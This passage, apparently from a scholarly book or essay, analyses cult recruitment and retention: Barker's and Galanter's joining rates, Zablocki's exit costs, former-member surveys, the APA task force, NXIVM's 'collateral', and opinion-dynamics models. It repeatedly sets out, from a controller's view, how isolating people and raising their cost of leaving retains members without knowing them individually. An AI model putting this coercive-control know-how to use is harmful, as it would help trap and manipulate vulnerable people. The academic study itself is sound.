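He wrote this account years later, when he regarded the course as a form of thought reform, so he may have sharpened the story. Still, it fits Lifton's view that the rest of thought reform depends on controlling communication. The organisers lost these five men through a gap in night-time supervision, which they could have closed without understanding the men any better. He also reports that one of the five had a psychotic breakdown on the sixth evening. About a dozen members gathered round the man and persuaded him to stay for the next, 21-day course, and they expelled him only when he got worse. If this is accurate, they used their ordinary methods on someone whose condition they had badly misread.

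### How many joined

Barker followed more than a thousand people who attended workshops in the London area during 1979. She reports in *And the wisdom to know the difference* (2003) that 90 per cent did not join. Most of those who did join left of their own accord within two years.

Later writers give several versions of these results. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, a collection of extracts, includes two, one by the economist Laurence Iannaccone and one by the Christian writers Bob and Gretchen Passantino.

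| Outcome | Share of workshop guests | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Joined at all | 10% | Barker |
| Joined for more than a week | 10% | Sexton |
| | 8% | The Passantinos |
| | Fewer than 25% | Iannaccone |
| Full-time member after one year | 5% | Iannaccone |
| Still a member after two years | 4% | Sexton |
| | Under 4% | The Passantinos |

The figures conflict less than they seem to. If a tenth of the guests joined and most of the joiners left within two years, fewer than 5 per cent of the guests remained, which agrees with both two-year figures. Iannaccone's 5 per cent after one year falls between the joining rate and the two-year figures. His "fewer than 25 per cent" is true of a joining rate of 8 or 10 per cent, but it makes recruitment sound more successful than it was. The Passantinos make the opposite mistake when they write that 90 per cent had "no further involvement".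 Barker says only that these people did not join, and some may have gone on to a longer course without joining. The best summary is that about ten guests in a hundred joined and about four were still members two years later.

Barker notes that the church invited people to a workshop once they thought it might have something worthwhile to offer them, so the guests were not a cross-section of London. The yield is much lower when counted from an earlier stage. Iannaccone writes that fewer than one in 200 of those who visited a centre were still in the movement two years later. If roughly forty lasting members came out of Barker's workshops, and all of them had first visited a centre, that rate implies more than 8,000 visitors.

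Barker's opponents called her a cult apologist. She had dealings with the church, and in *Religious Movements* (1986) she lists herself among the scholars who defended going to conferences it sponsored. Her low recruitment figures helped the church answer the charge of brainwashing, but they were embarrassing for an organisation that judged its members by the guests they brought in. An American researcher also found almost the same recruitment rate.

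### Outside ties

In *Psychological Induction into the Large Group* (1980), the psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied 104 potential converts in a 21-day sequence of workshops. About 74 of them (71 per cent) left after the two-day opening weekend, 21 stayed longer but dropped out, and 9 (9 per cent) joined. With a sample this small, the true rate of joining could be between about 4 and 16 per cent.

Galanter then compared the joiners with the late dropouts. The joiners had weaker outside ties, but they did not differ from the dropouts in how far they accepted the church's beliefs or how close they felt to the group.

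We would expect this if people's surroundings had a large influence on whether they joined. Two guests might have heard the same lectures, like the same people and half believe the same doctrine. One would have to leave his girlfriend and the old friends he shares a flat with to move into a centre. The other has just arrived in the country and knows hardly anyone outside the workshop. The course takes up the same hours for both men, but it makes up far more of the second man's social life.

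Some members had joined in this position. A young Finn called Tuiila told The Spectator (1981) that she had been working at Selfridges in London for only a few weeks when another Finn stopped her in the street. She was so pleased to meet a compatriot that she joined almost at once. The Harvard Crimson found that student recruits had typically met the church on holiday or during a term away from college. One of them thought that recruiters were looking for people's weak points, and may have been right, but a recruiter can tell that someone is travelling alone without knowing anything about their psychology.

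Self-selection could produce the same result. People with few ties may already be looking for a community, and some of them might have joined after an ordinary evening lecture. Unhappiness may have led others both to drift away from old friends and to attend the workshop in hope of a new start. Weak ties would then predict who joined, but the workshop's control over guests' company would have contributed little. A guest who has nearly decided to join may also describe old friends less warmly than before. Galanter observed the ties that people already had. To separate self-selection from the workshop's influence, a researcher would have to vary guests' contact with outsiders at random, for example by sending a randomly chosen half home every night.

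The finding that beliefs made no difference is also weaker than it looks. Most guests who disliked the doctrine or the people had probably left after the first weekend, so the thirty who remained would have had similar views of both. And a comparison of nine people with twenty-one reliably detects only differences of more than a full standard deviation, so it could have missed a substantial effect of beliefs.

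### What a low yield can show

Opponents of the church had told parents that its techniques were irresistible and irreversible, and Barker was testing that claim. If it were true, everyone who came to a workshop should have become a compliant member and stayed one. Nine in ten did not join, so the claim is false. She concluded that the workshop alone could not explain who joined and that the guests' own characteristics must also matter. Most sociologists who studied such movements also rejected the idea of brainwashing, while its defenders were mainly psychologists and psychiatrists. Charlotte Allen's *Brainwashed!* (1998) reports a broader argument from the sociologist David Bromley, who thought that the low recruitment, high turnover and short lives of cults in general were all reasons for serious doubt about brainwashing.

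Critics of the church reply that no responsible person ever said its methods worked on everyone, and they find 4 per cent remarkable. They estimate that about 1 per cent of the audience at one of Billy Graham's evangelical rallies came forward. Those people then went home to their families and jobs, while the church's recruits gave up their former lives after a short course.

The critics are right that a method can be powerful for a few people and useless for the rest. But their comparison with Graham is unfair, because they count everyone in his audience but only the church's contacts who were interested enough to come for a weekend. Counting everyone who visited a centre brings the church's yield below half of one per cent. However, moving into a centre and working unpaid is a far greater commitment than walking to the front of a stadium. The two figures measure such different things that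 comparing them shows very little.

Some critics also define mind control by the conditions a group creates, whatever proportion of people it recruits. Under that definition, no figures, including Barker's, could count against the idea. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing* (2020) identifies a related confusion, in which some writers use "brainwashing" for a psychological condition and others for a social programme. Barker's count is strong evidence that the workshops did not reliably produce the condition. It does not show whether the church ran a programme designed to produce it, because that depends on what happened in the workshops.

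Neither side has a comparison group of people who heard the same doctrine at evening classes instead of on the residential course. If four guests in a hundred become lasting members, the course may have added all four, or only one if the other three would have become lasting members after evening classes anyway. Barker's figures are consistent with either possibility.

Barker showed that a workshop was not enough to convert most guests, but the surroundings may still have been necessary for the few who did join. The sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark proposed a model of conversion along these lines, and Lofland had studied the church's first small group on the American West Coast. As Snow and Phillips summarise the model in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, no one converts fully without certain conditions in their situation, however predisposed they are, and each added condition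 makes conversion more likely.

Personal characteristics must have mattered, but Barker had trouble finding ones that distinguished the people who joined. They were not the ones who had seemed especially weak or suggestible. Sexton reports that British members resembled the British control group more than they resembled members in America or the rest of Europe. One of the best indicators was a question about what people's ideals in life had been when they met the church. Those who joined were especially likely to have wanted "something" without knowing what, but the same must have been true of many people in their twenties who never attended a workshop.

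### Fifty members or one

If 4 per cent of guests become lasting members, a branch needs 50 ÷ 0.04 = 1,250 guests to gain an average of 50 members. If the guests decide independently, the standard deviation of the total is √(1,250 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 7, so the branch has roughly a 95 per cent chance of gaining between 36 and 64 members. To be 95 per cent sure of gaining at least 50, it needs nearly 1,600 guests.

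The total is predictable because surprises cancel out. One guest who seemed certain to stay goes home, and another who seemed bored moves in. For *n* guests who each have a probability *p* of becoming lasting members, the standard deviation as a share of the expected total is √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)). With 1,250 guests this is about 14 per cent. With one guest it is 490 per cent, because the expected total is 0.04 members and the actual result must be 0 or 1.

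Real guests are less independent than this, because they arrive with friends and share a leader and a mood with everyone else at the workshop. If guests came in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.05 between the decisions of any two in a group, the standard deviation would rise to about 10 and the likely range would widen to between 30 and 70. A newspaper scandal could also lower the yield everywhere, and inviting more people would not average out that effect.

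At such a low yield, a member who wanted 84 lasting disciples would have to bring about 2,100 people to workshops. According to the Passantinos, the former member Steven Hassan recalled a target of one new recruit per member per month, and he brought in only two people during his first three months. Barker also thought that high turnover could explain why British membership stayed so small while opponents kept hearing of new recruits. When she said on the radio that there were fewer than 150 members in the country, many indignant listeners complained to the station.

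In Galanter's study, 9 per cent of all the guests joined the church, but about 30 per cent of those who remained after the first two days did. Because uninterested guests went home, the staff could concentrate on a much more promising group without having predicted who would be in it.

If a branch wants to recruit Clara, the widow with the large house, its chance of gaining her as a lasting member is probably below 4 per cent, because that figure comes from people who were already interested. Suppose the branch had a questionnaire that correctly picked out 90 per cent of future lasting members and wrongly picked out only 10 per cent of everyone else. Among 1,000 guests, it would select 36 of the 40 who would last and 96 who would not, so nearly three-quarters of those selected would still leave. The branch could learn from the questionnaire that Clara was a better prospect than most. To change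 her mind, it would also have to know what would persuade her, which it could not learn from a count of how many other people joined.

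## Keeping members: former members' reports and comparisons between groups

Most of the people who joined the Unification Church in Barker's study left within two years. Those who stayed had already heard all the lectures, so a theory of recruitment explains little about why they stayed. By then they lived in the church's centres, worked for it unpaid and spent their days with other members, and anyone who considered leaving faced losing all of this at once.

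### Brainwashing as a theory of staying

The American sociologist Benjamin Zablocki (2005) thinks brainwashing happens in this later period. His theory does not cover how groups recruit members, because he assumes that an attractive leader can always find some among the many people looking for something to join. He wants to explain how a group then turns some ordinary members into "deployable agents", who carry out its wishes even when nobody is watching.

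According to Zablocki, groups do this with methods similar to those Lifton and Schein described in China. They attack the member's old identity, demand repeated confessions, and alternate between giving and withholding love. A member who goes through this comes to believe whatever the leader currently teaches and cannot bear rejection by the others. Both changes raise the member's *exit costs*, which are what the member expects to lose by leaving. Once these are high enough, obeying even a repugnant order can seem better than expulsion. In an earlier article, *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), Zablocki treats brainwashing as only one of several things that raise exit costs.

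Zablocki proposes to measure exit costs by the bribe it would take to get someone to leave. A member who would leave for $1,000 has lower exit costs than one who would refuse anything under $1,000,000. But a contented nun might also refuse a million dollars, because the bribe measures how much better a person thinks it is to stay than to go, including everything good about staying. Zablocki also looks for panic or terror at the prospect of losing the group. This is a better sign that a member is trapped, though many happily married people would also panic at the thought of losing their spouse.

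His theory also explains why groups would go to this trouble. Watching members takes people away from more useful work, and it is hardly possible when members travel alone. A group whose members obey without supervision saves those resources, and Zablocki predicts that it will keep up a brainwashing programme only where the programme saves more than it uses. A member who sells flowers in a distant city brings the money back because his friends and his bed are at the centre. Exit costs can therefore reduce the need for monitoring, much as monitoring can reduce the need to predict what each member will do.

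Zablocki deliberately left differences between individuals out of the theory. He compares it to the research on conformity that followed the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments. Those researchers first described a pressure that acts on people in general, then used it to find out who resists. A controller could apply the theory without modelling individual members. But Zablocki did not study how much leaders know about their members, so the theory does not show whether leaders manage without that knowledge.

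The psychologist Dick Anthony objected that if these groups trapped people, they should lose fewer members than other new religions do, and that Zablocki had no evidence that they do. The available figures seem to count against the theory. The sociologist James T. Richardson reported that more than 57,000 people had joined The Family, formerly the Children of God, over 25 years, and that it had only about 3,000 adult members left. Zablocki replied that turnover is the wrong measure, because an organisation can lose most of its recruits and still have a stable, highly committed core. This is a reasonable answer, but if only the core goes through the whole process, exit costs of this kind explain the behaviour of only a small minority.

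### Housing, work, money, marriage and friends

A group can also make leaving harder through the practical arrangements of its members' lives, without any confessions. In *Lived experiences of cults and high-control groups*, the state parliament of Victoria, Australia, summarises 317 responses that one of its committees received to an online questionnaire in 2025. Most respondents who described pressure to stay named the threat of expulsion followed by shunning, in which members, often including parents or children, had to cut off all contact with anyone who left.

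Respondents also described problems with work and money. One woman wrote that her group had discouraged girls from higher education, so she gave up university and worked in the family business. When she needed other work after a divorce, she could find only minimum-wage jobs. Others had handed over large parts of their income or worked for the group for little or no pay. A member who has done this for ten years may have no savings for a deposit on a flat and no employer outside the group who can give a reference.

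Marriage can also make it harder for a member to leave. Respondents described groups in which members needed their leaders' approval to date or marry and rarely had romantic relationships with outsiders. Someone who leaves such a group may lose a spouse who stays, and perhaps the children too. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, lists a spouse, children, a home and broken ties with old friends among the things that make leaving harder, but adds that most groups have a high turnover.

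These losses are worse in combination. Most people who lose a job still have a home, and if they lose that too, a friend may take them in. A member whose landlord, employer and friends all belong to the group would, by leaving, lose the job, the home and the friends' help at once.

A leader can impose nearly all of this by general rules. The rules burden some members more than others, since a man of 22 whose parents have a spare room can leave far more easily than a mother of three who grew up in the group. But losing their savings makes leaving harder for almost everyone, and the leader does not need to know how much harder for each person. This is an advantage over persuasion, where an argument that convinces one listener may put off another.

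The rules can also drive people away. Members who have to give up their wages and ask permission to marry have more reason to leave, even if they have fewer resources to do so. A leader has to guess whether a new rule will keep more members than it drives away, or try it and count how many stay and how many leave.

Many members become involved through family rather than through recruitment of the kind Barker's workshop guests experienced. In Victoria, 63.4 per cent of respondents had become involved by birth, marriage or following a relative. We can learn nothing from recruitment counts about people born into a group. They may have no outside ties to lose, and they have lived since childhood with everything the group can take from them.

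### Communes that lasted

Researchers can rarely measure what members of a closed group would lose by leaving, but they can find out how long groups last. In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared thirty American communities founded between 1780 and 1860, nine of which had lasted at least 25 years. The nine were more likely than the others to have asked members to hand over their property, give up pleasures such as alcohol, loosen their ties to outsiders, and confess or accept criticism in front of the group.

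This looks like good evidence that people are more likely to stay when leaving would mean losing something, particularly property they have handed over. But Kanter compared only thirty communities on many practices, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The practices also tended to occur together, often in religious communities, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered.

*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested the *costly signalling* theory of religion using data on the constraints and rituals of 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Any commune has a problem with people who eat the food and avoid the work. The theory is that if membership also requires fasting, plain clothes and long services, people who care little about the commune will not think it worth the trouble, and those who remain can trust one another more. Religious communes with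 more of these requirements did last longer, but secular communes with more of them did not.

Some of a group's requirements can give a member a reason to leave, while others can give him a reason to stay. A ban on coffee ends when he leaves, so it gives him a small reason to go. If he signed over his farm when he joined and cannot get it back, he has a large reason to stay. A total that counts both kinds of requirement cannot show whether the communes lasted because members had too much to lose by leaving. The difference between religious and secular communes also suggests that the requirements alone were not enough, and that members had to believe the requirements had a point.

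Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) got a different result for modern communes in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, which followed 454 American communes listed by the Fellowship for Intentional Community from 1995 onwards. Religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they adjusted for other factors. They point out that earlier researchers who found that religion helped had typically made no such adjustment. Communes were more likely to survive if they had more members, owned their land and had already lasted longer. These findings have more to do with the ordinary problems of running a small organisation than with controlling members' minds.

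All three studies measure how well groups survive, which can differ greatly from how well they keep members. A commune of 100 people that loses 30 members a year and recruits another 30 can last for a century, although the average member stays only about three years and four months. Another commune might keep every member until foreclosure on its land forces it to close. Strict rules may also help a group survive by deterring half-hearted applicants. The group would then be more committed than others even though the rules had not changed any member's commitment.

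### What former members report

Researchers have mostly gathered evidence about individuals by asking people who left. For *The Group Psychological Abuse Scale* (1994), Chambers, Langone and colleagues sent about 800 questionnaires, mostly through a network of former cult members and the mailing list of the American Family Foundation, an organisation critical of cults. They received 308 replies from former members of 101 groups, who had stayed almost seven years on average. Respondents rated 112 statements about their group from 1, "not at all characteristic", to 5, "very characteristic". The researchers used factor analysis, which finds statements that people tend to rate alike, to select 28 statements in four sets of seven.

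| Set of statements | Average rating (1 to 5) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mind control | 4.52 | Members feel part of an elite |
| Compliance | 4.18 | Members must consult leaders about decisions |
| Anxious dependency | 3.79 | Leaving means damnation |
| Exploitation | 3.28 | Raising money is a major goal |

The total can run from 28 to 140, and the average was 110.7. Chambers and colleagues found this significantly higher than 84, the middle of the scale, which is the score of someone who answers "not sure" to everything. That comparison doesn't show how former members of an army regiment or a strict boarding school would answer.

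The high mind control score is especially hard to interpret. Two of its seven statements amount to claims that the group used "mind control" and "coercive persuasion". Most respondents had been in touch with organisations that explain cults in these terms, so their agreement partly shows that they had accepted the explanation. The compliance statements are better evidence about members' surroundings because they concern things a person could observe, such as whether members lived together or whether leaders set rules about sex. The final scale has no statement about isolation. The researchers had asked whether members avoided family and friends, but dropped the question because the answers were related to several sets of statements.

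Respondents also rated their reasons for leaving, on a scale where 1 meant very important and 2 meant important. Becoming aware of manipulation averaged 1.59, a disillusioning experience with the leader 1.65, and time spent away from the group 1.98. The rating for time away is consistent with the idea that the group's influence depended on its members' surroundings, though people who already have doubts may also choose to spend more time away.

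Adams (1993) made a more useful comparison in a thesis described by Chambers and colleagues. Adams gave the scale to former members of the Cincinnati Church of Christ, which many people called a cult, and of InterVarsity Christian Fellowship, a mainstream campus organisation. The former church members scored much higher on all four sets of statements. Both groups were Christian and all the respondents had left, so neither fact explains the difference. The church's reputation may explain some of the difference, since its former members would have known what critics said about it.

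A survey's results can depend heavily on who answers it. Langone (2005) compared the 1994 sample with one that Conway, Siegelman and Coggins described in 1986. Both teams had recruited respondents in much the same way, by asking contacts to pass on the questionnaire.

| | Conway, Siegelman and Coggins | Langone |
|---|---|---|
| Groups represented | 48 | 101 |
| Former Unification Church members | 44% | 5% |
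| Deprogrammed | 70% | 13% |
| Average years in the group | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Average age at joining | 21 | 24.8 |

The earlier survey suggested that a typical cult member was a college student who joined the Moonies and whose parents had someone talk him into leaving. Langone says that many critics of cults pictured members this way because these were the families who came to them for help. The deprogramming figures also matter because Richardson argued that deprogramming often taught people that they had been brainwashed, and that they then reported this to researchers as their own experience.

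Later researchers have improved the questionnaires more than the samples. *Psychometric properties of the Spanish version of the Group Psychological Abuse Scale* sorted the scale's statements into three sets instead of four, but used only 61 former members. A study of 138 English-speaking former members, summarised by ICSA, the successor to the American Family Foundation, supported the original four sets. *Development and validation of the Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale* also used 138 self-identified former members of abusive groups, who reported more distress than the general population, though some may have been distressed before they joined.

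*Group Psychological Abuse Perpetration* reports the largest comparison, covering 1,480 former members of various groups, of whom 946 were victims of group psychological abuse and 534 were not. Its scale distinguished victims from non-victims very well. Because all of them had left a group, leaving cannot explain the difference. But the evidence still depends on what people remember and how they now judge it, and people who have come to see a group as abusive may remember its rules as harsher than they seemed at the time.

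Among the Victorian respondents, 77.9 per cent reported isolation from family and friends, 55.5 per cent surveillance or monitoring, 51.7 per cent financial control or exploitation, and 81.7 per cent pressure to stay or fear of punishment for leaving. At least 26 per cent must therefore have reported this pressure or fear without reporting surveillance. We would expect this if making it hard to leave can partly replace watching people, although some respondents may have been watched without noticing.

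The percentages are poor evidence of how common such practices are, because the committee had invited people to describe harmful tactics and every experience on its list, apart from "other", was harmful. About 15 per cent of respondents described someone else's experiences. A person who had left a strict church on good terms had little reason to take part. The committee's final report, tabled in July 2026, contains 98 findings, according to the Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults* (2026). Doherty (2026), in *Anti-Cultism Down Under. 1. The Victorian Inquiry Report Release Debacle*, called the survey methodologically unsound and complained that the public hearings consisted almost entirely of aggrieved former members and other critics. He was right about the survey. He also acknowledged that some of the allegations of abuse had substance.

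### Files and secrets

Neither the 28 statements in Chambers and colleagues' scale nor the Victorian questions cover how well leaders knew their members. But one Victorian respondent volunteered that the recruiter in their group pretended to be another newcomer and made friends with the recruit, and that the recruiter's job was to "pass on information to their higher ups about you". The leaders could have used such reports to predict what each recruit would do, or simply to learn who was losing interest or which subjects to bring up at the next meeting.

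In 1983, the planners of an American Psychological Association inquiry made a bolder claim. They wrote in a memorandum, quoted in *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association* (Amitrani and Di Marzio, 2000), that many religious organisations used recruitment techniques "which are the equivalent of psychological assessment". If so, these groups were relying on something much closer to a model of each individual. But the claim was part of the argument for holding the inquiry, which had not yet produced any results.

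The criminal case against Keith Raniere shows more clearly how a group can use personal information. Raniere led NXIVM, a company near Albany, New York, that sold self-improvement courses. Within it he set up DOS, a secret society of women in which "masters" recruited "slaves". Before a recruit could learn much about the society, she had to hand over "collateral", such as sexually explicit photographs, a letter making damaging accusations against her own family, or rights to her property, and later she had to supply more. The women understood that DOS might release this material if they left or talked about the society. In 2019 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Raniere of racketeering, sex trafficking and forced labour conspiracy, among other crimes.

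The standard procedure required every recruit to provide personal collateral, and she knew which photograph or accusation would do her the most harm. As with Father Luca and his judge, the person under pressure supplied the knowledge that the controller lacked. Her master did not need to predict when she might want to leave, because the threat would be there whenever she did.

The collateral therefore served mainly to make leaving riskier. A master who read a woman's worst secrets may also have learned how to persuade her, but the collateral did not let Raniere foresee which women would defy him. Several left in 2017 despite the threat, and one of them, the actress Sarah Edmondson, showed The New York Times the brand the society had burned into her skin.

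One case cannot establish how other groups use confessions or counselling records. It does show that a thick file on a member is poor evidence that anyone has used it to predict her behaviour, because a group can use the file to threaten her without ever analysing it.

### What the American Psychological Association rejected

Both sides in the dispute over brainwashing have cited the American Psychological Association (APA) as an authority. In the 1980s its Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility for Psychology set up a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who testified against new religious movements in court, chaired it, and Langone was a member.

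Singer, Goldstein and colleagues (1986), in *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*, defined a totalist cult as a group that shows excessive devotion to a person, idea or thing and uses unethical manipulation to advance its leaders' goals. Their examples of manipulation included isolating members from friends and family, managing information and promoting fear of leaving. They concluded that such techniques had seriously harmed thousands of people, but admitted that no reliable data existed for comparing how often harm occurred in religious cults and in mainstream society.

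Thomas (1986), in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*, told the task force that board members mostly thought its report was good, though some had mixed feelings about its narrow scope. The board then sent the report to two of its own members and two outside experts for review. One outside expert, the social psychologist Jeffrey Fisher, wrote that the task force had an extremely difficult job because no good data existed, but that its conclusions often did not match its evidence. He added that defining cults as manipulative does not make any particular group manipulative, which has to be established by investigating the group. The other outside expert, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, wrote that "brainwashing" was not a recognised theoretical concept and explained nothing, and that psychologists should admit how little they knew about techniques of persuasion and control.

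The board gave its decision on 11 May 1987 in a short memorandum headed *Final Report of the Task Force* (1987). It said that it was "unable to accept" the report and that the report generally lacked the scientific rigour and even-handed critical approach needed for the association's approval. It told task force members not to imply that the board supported their views. Finally, it said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue.

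By then the association had already taken a position in court and withdrawn it. In February 1987 it joined a brief in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association*, a case former members had brought against the Unification Church. The brief said that the scientific community did not accept the theory of coercive persuasion as applied to new religious movements. A few weeks later the association's directors voted narrowly to withdraw because the task force had not finished its work. Fowler and Bigg (1989), in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn*, explain that the withdrawal was procedural. The association told the court that it was not endorsing the opposite view and might later agree with the brief.

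The Italian scholar Massimo Introvigne later wrote that the association had officially declared theories of brainwashing in religious movements unscientific. Amitrani and Di Marzio tracked down the memorandum and found no such declaration in it. They were right, but their correction does little to support the theory. According to Fowler and Bigg's summary, the reviewers found that the task force's report had no scientific merit and that the studies behind it lacked rigour. The board thus rejected one report and its evidence, but left undecided whether religious groups use such techniques on their members and how well the techniques work.

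Richardson went further than the board, arguing that Lifton and Schein had studied small samples of people under physical coercion and that later theorists had stretched their findings to cover people who were free to leave. He also pointed to research, including Galanter's, in which members often reported less distress after joining. If that is right, some members stay because they feel better in the group, and a theory that explains staying by how hard it is to leave must account for this.

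Anthony and Robbins (2004), in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*, attack what they call the extrinsic model, in which outside techniques overwhelm a passive person whose own motives hardly matter. The model treats psychological pressure as controlling people as completely as imprisonment. They argue that Lifton and Schein never held this view and that research on converts contradicts it. They propose instead that totalist movements attract people with certain predispositions and then exaggerate those predispositions.

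Their criticism is strong against the claim that such groups turn members into robots, but weaker against the claim that exit costs keep members from leaving. A tenant who stays in a bad flat because moving is expensive still has free will, and Zablocki makes the same point about constraints in general. He also sorted Anthony's earlier critique of him into 98 propositions and found none that was both relevant and correct, but this count is not very informative because he was judging his own case.

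Zablocki suggests a more helpful test of the theory, in which researchers would measure members' exit costs before and after the process he describes to see whether those costs had risen. They would also need similar members who had not gone through the process, to separate its effect from that of spending years in a group. Surveys of former members cannot provide these measurements because they begin after people have left, and they miss anyone whose exit costs were too high to leave.

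## Formal models of influence through a person's surroundings

With a formal model, researchers can state an assumption about how people respond to their surroundings precisely enough for anyone to calculate its consequences, including which facts about a person a controller would not need to know. The model cannot supply the missing measurements of what members would lose by leaving.

### Averaging other people's views

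In the simplest model of social influence, an opinion is a number, and people repeatedly average their own opinion with those of their contacts. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces the model to the social psychologist French, who wanted to measure each person's power over a group's opinion, and the statistician DeGroot, who proposed it as a way for experts to agree on a probability.

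Suppose a newcomer's belief in a doctrine can run from 0 (complete rejection) to 1 (complete acceptance). In each round she keeps a weight *w* on her current view and divides the rest equally among her contacts. A share *s* of the contacts always say 1 and the others always say 0, so their average is *s*. Her next view is

*x*(*t* + 1) = *w* · *x*(*t*) + (1 − *w*) · *s*

Subtracting *s* from both sides gives *x*(*t* + 1) − *s* = *w* · (*x*(*t*) − *s*). Each round multiplies the distance between her view and *s* by *w*. If *w* is below 1, that distance shrinks towards zero, so her view approaches *s* wherever it started.

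If all her contacts say 1 and she starts at 0, giving her own view a weight of *w* = 0.9, her view after *t* rounds is 1 − 0.9ᵗ. It passes 0.5 after 7 rounds and 0.9 after 22. With *w* = 0.5 it passes 0.9 after 4 rounds, and with *w* = 0.99 it takes 230. Her view approaches 1 for any *w* below 1, and *w* affects only how long this takes. If *w* is exactly 1, her view never changes.

On these assumptions, a controller who decides whom the newcomer hears needs to know whom she trusts, but not what she believed on arrival. He needs to know *w* only to predict when she will adopt the group's view. If one of ten equally trusted contacts says 0 and the rest say 1, she settles at 0.9, although in Asch's conformity experiments a lone dissenter made far more difference than that. If the dissenter is an old friend whose word counts as much as everyone else's combined, she settles at 0.5. If the controller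 cuts off all her outside contacts, he does not have to find out which of them matter.

The contacts need not all be fixed believers. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that if some people never change their minds, and everyone else listens to them directly or through others, the views of these stubborn people alone determine the group's final opinions. A leader who listens to nobody can therefore persuade members who have never met him. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019) prove in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* that this also happens when each person's opinion at any moment is a random yes or no.

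The same equation also describes how a conversion fades. A convinced member who goes home to people who all say 0 falls below 0.1 after 22 rounds. Most of the released prisoners whom Hinkle and Wolff followed returned to roughly their earlier beliefs within months. But plain averaging cannot explain the few whose conversion lasted among people who did not share it.

### Holding on to the initial view

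Averaging eventually wipes out every difference between newcomers who hear the same people, which is hard to square with prisons and workshops where the same programme had very different results. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added an attachment to the initial view. Each person has a *susceptibility* λ between 0 and 1, and the rule becomes

*x*(*t* + 1) = λ · [*w* · *x*(*t*) + (1 − *w*) · *s*] + (1 − λ) · *x*(0)

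The expression in square brackets is the old average. A person with λ = 1 follows it completely, and a person with λ = 0 never leaves her starting point.

Take two newcomers who start at 0, put no weight on their current view and hear only people whose view *s* is 1. One has a susceptibility λ of 0.9 and the other 0.3. They settle at 0.9 and 0.3 after a single round, and further rounds don't move either of them. The weight *w* that a person puts on their current view now also affects the outcome. In general a person settles at [λ(1 − *w*)*s* + (1 − λ)*x*(0)] / (1 − λ*w*), so if the more susceptible newcomer keeps a weight of 0.9 on her current view, she settles at 0.47. Her contacts have only a small influence in each round, and her initial view pulls her back every time.

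Proskurnikov and Tempo give an example with four people whose opinions start at −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1, where the person at 0.6 never changes. Under plain averaging, all four end at 0.6. When the other three are also attached to their initial opinions, to the degree that they trust themselves, they settle at about 0.17, 0.35 and 0.67. The stubborn person draws them much closer together, but their opinions stay in the same order.

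This matters little to a controller who cares about the average. If half of a hundred newcomers have a susceptibility of 0.9 and half 0.3, their average view under full control will be 0.6, and he can learn that figure from last year's intake. If he needs one particular person to pass 0.8, he has to know her susceptibility. If it is 0.3, he cannot move her further by changing what her contacts say, because they all say 1 already. But if he monitors her, he can see that she has stopped at 0.3 and turn his attention to somebody else, without having predicted the result.

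*Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Bullo's judgement that this model is the only one of its kind to have been tested in a sustained series of experiments on people. Those experiments used small and medium-sized groups.

Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour*, tested how much it helps to know the individual. They asked 861 people online to estimate the proportions of colours or the number of objects in a picture. Participants saw other people's estimates and could revise their own twice. The median participant moved about a third of the way towards the group's average the first time and about a fifth of the way the second time.

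The researchers then predicted the final answers in games they had not used to fit the model. Assuming that everyone was influenced to the same typical degree cut the prediction error by 31 per cent in one task and 18 per cent in the other, compared with assuming that nobody would change their answer. Estimating each person's susceptibility separately gave worse predictions than assuming no change, unless the researchers had data from more than five of that person's earlier games. Personality, education and gender did not predict who was easily influenced. More than two-thirds of the remaining error came from people's own inconsistency, which no model could have removed.

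This is good evidence that a general regularity can beat an individual model built on too little information. However, the participants were strangers guessing at colours who had no reason to defend their first answers, and the researchers knew those answers. A group that has watched a member for months also has far more than five observations. The shrinking influence is a reason not to apply the 22 rounds to real groups. If influence kept shrinking at the same rate from round to round, a person whose contacts all agreed would stop roughly 60 per cent of the way to their view.

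### The cost of leaving

Both models assume that nobody leaves the community. If one in ten of the remaining newcomers went home after each round, only about ten in a hundred would still be present for round 22.

A simple threshold model describes who stays. Let *A* be how much better a member thinks life would be outside the group than in it, not counting what they would lose by leaving. Let *c* be that loss. The member is willing to leave if *A* is greater than *c*. Suppose that *A* follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, across members, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that half of them think life outside would be better.

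| Exit cost | Willing to go now | Out of 200 members | Gone within a year if *A* changes at random every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | Nearly all |
| 1 | 16% | 32 | 87% |
| 2 | 2% | 5 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.1% | Fewer than 1 | 2% |

Raising the exit cost from 0 to 1 keeps 68 people who would otherwise have left, and the controller does not need to know who they are. The same arithmetic underlies Zablocki's account of exit costs, and it is consistent with Galanter's finding that people who joined the Unification Church had weaker outside ties than those who dropped out late.

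The last column matters because people's feelings change. If each member's *A* stayed fixed, a group with an exit cost of 2 would lose its five discontented members and no one else. If each member's *A* were drawn again every month, the group would lose about a quarter of its members in a year. Real members presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

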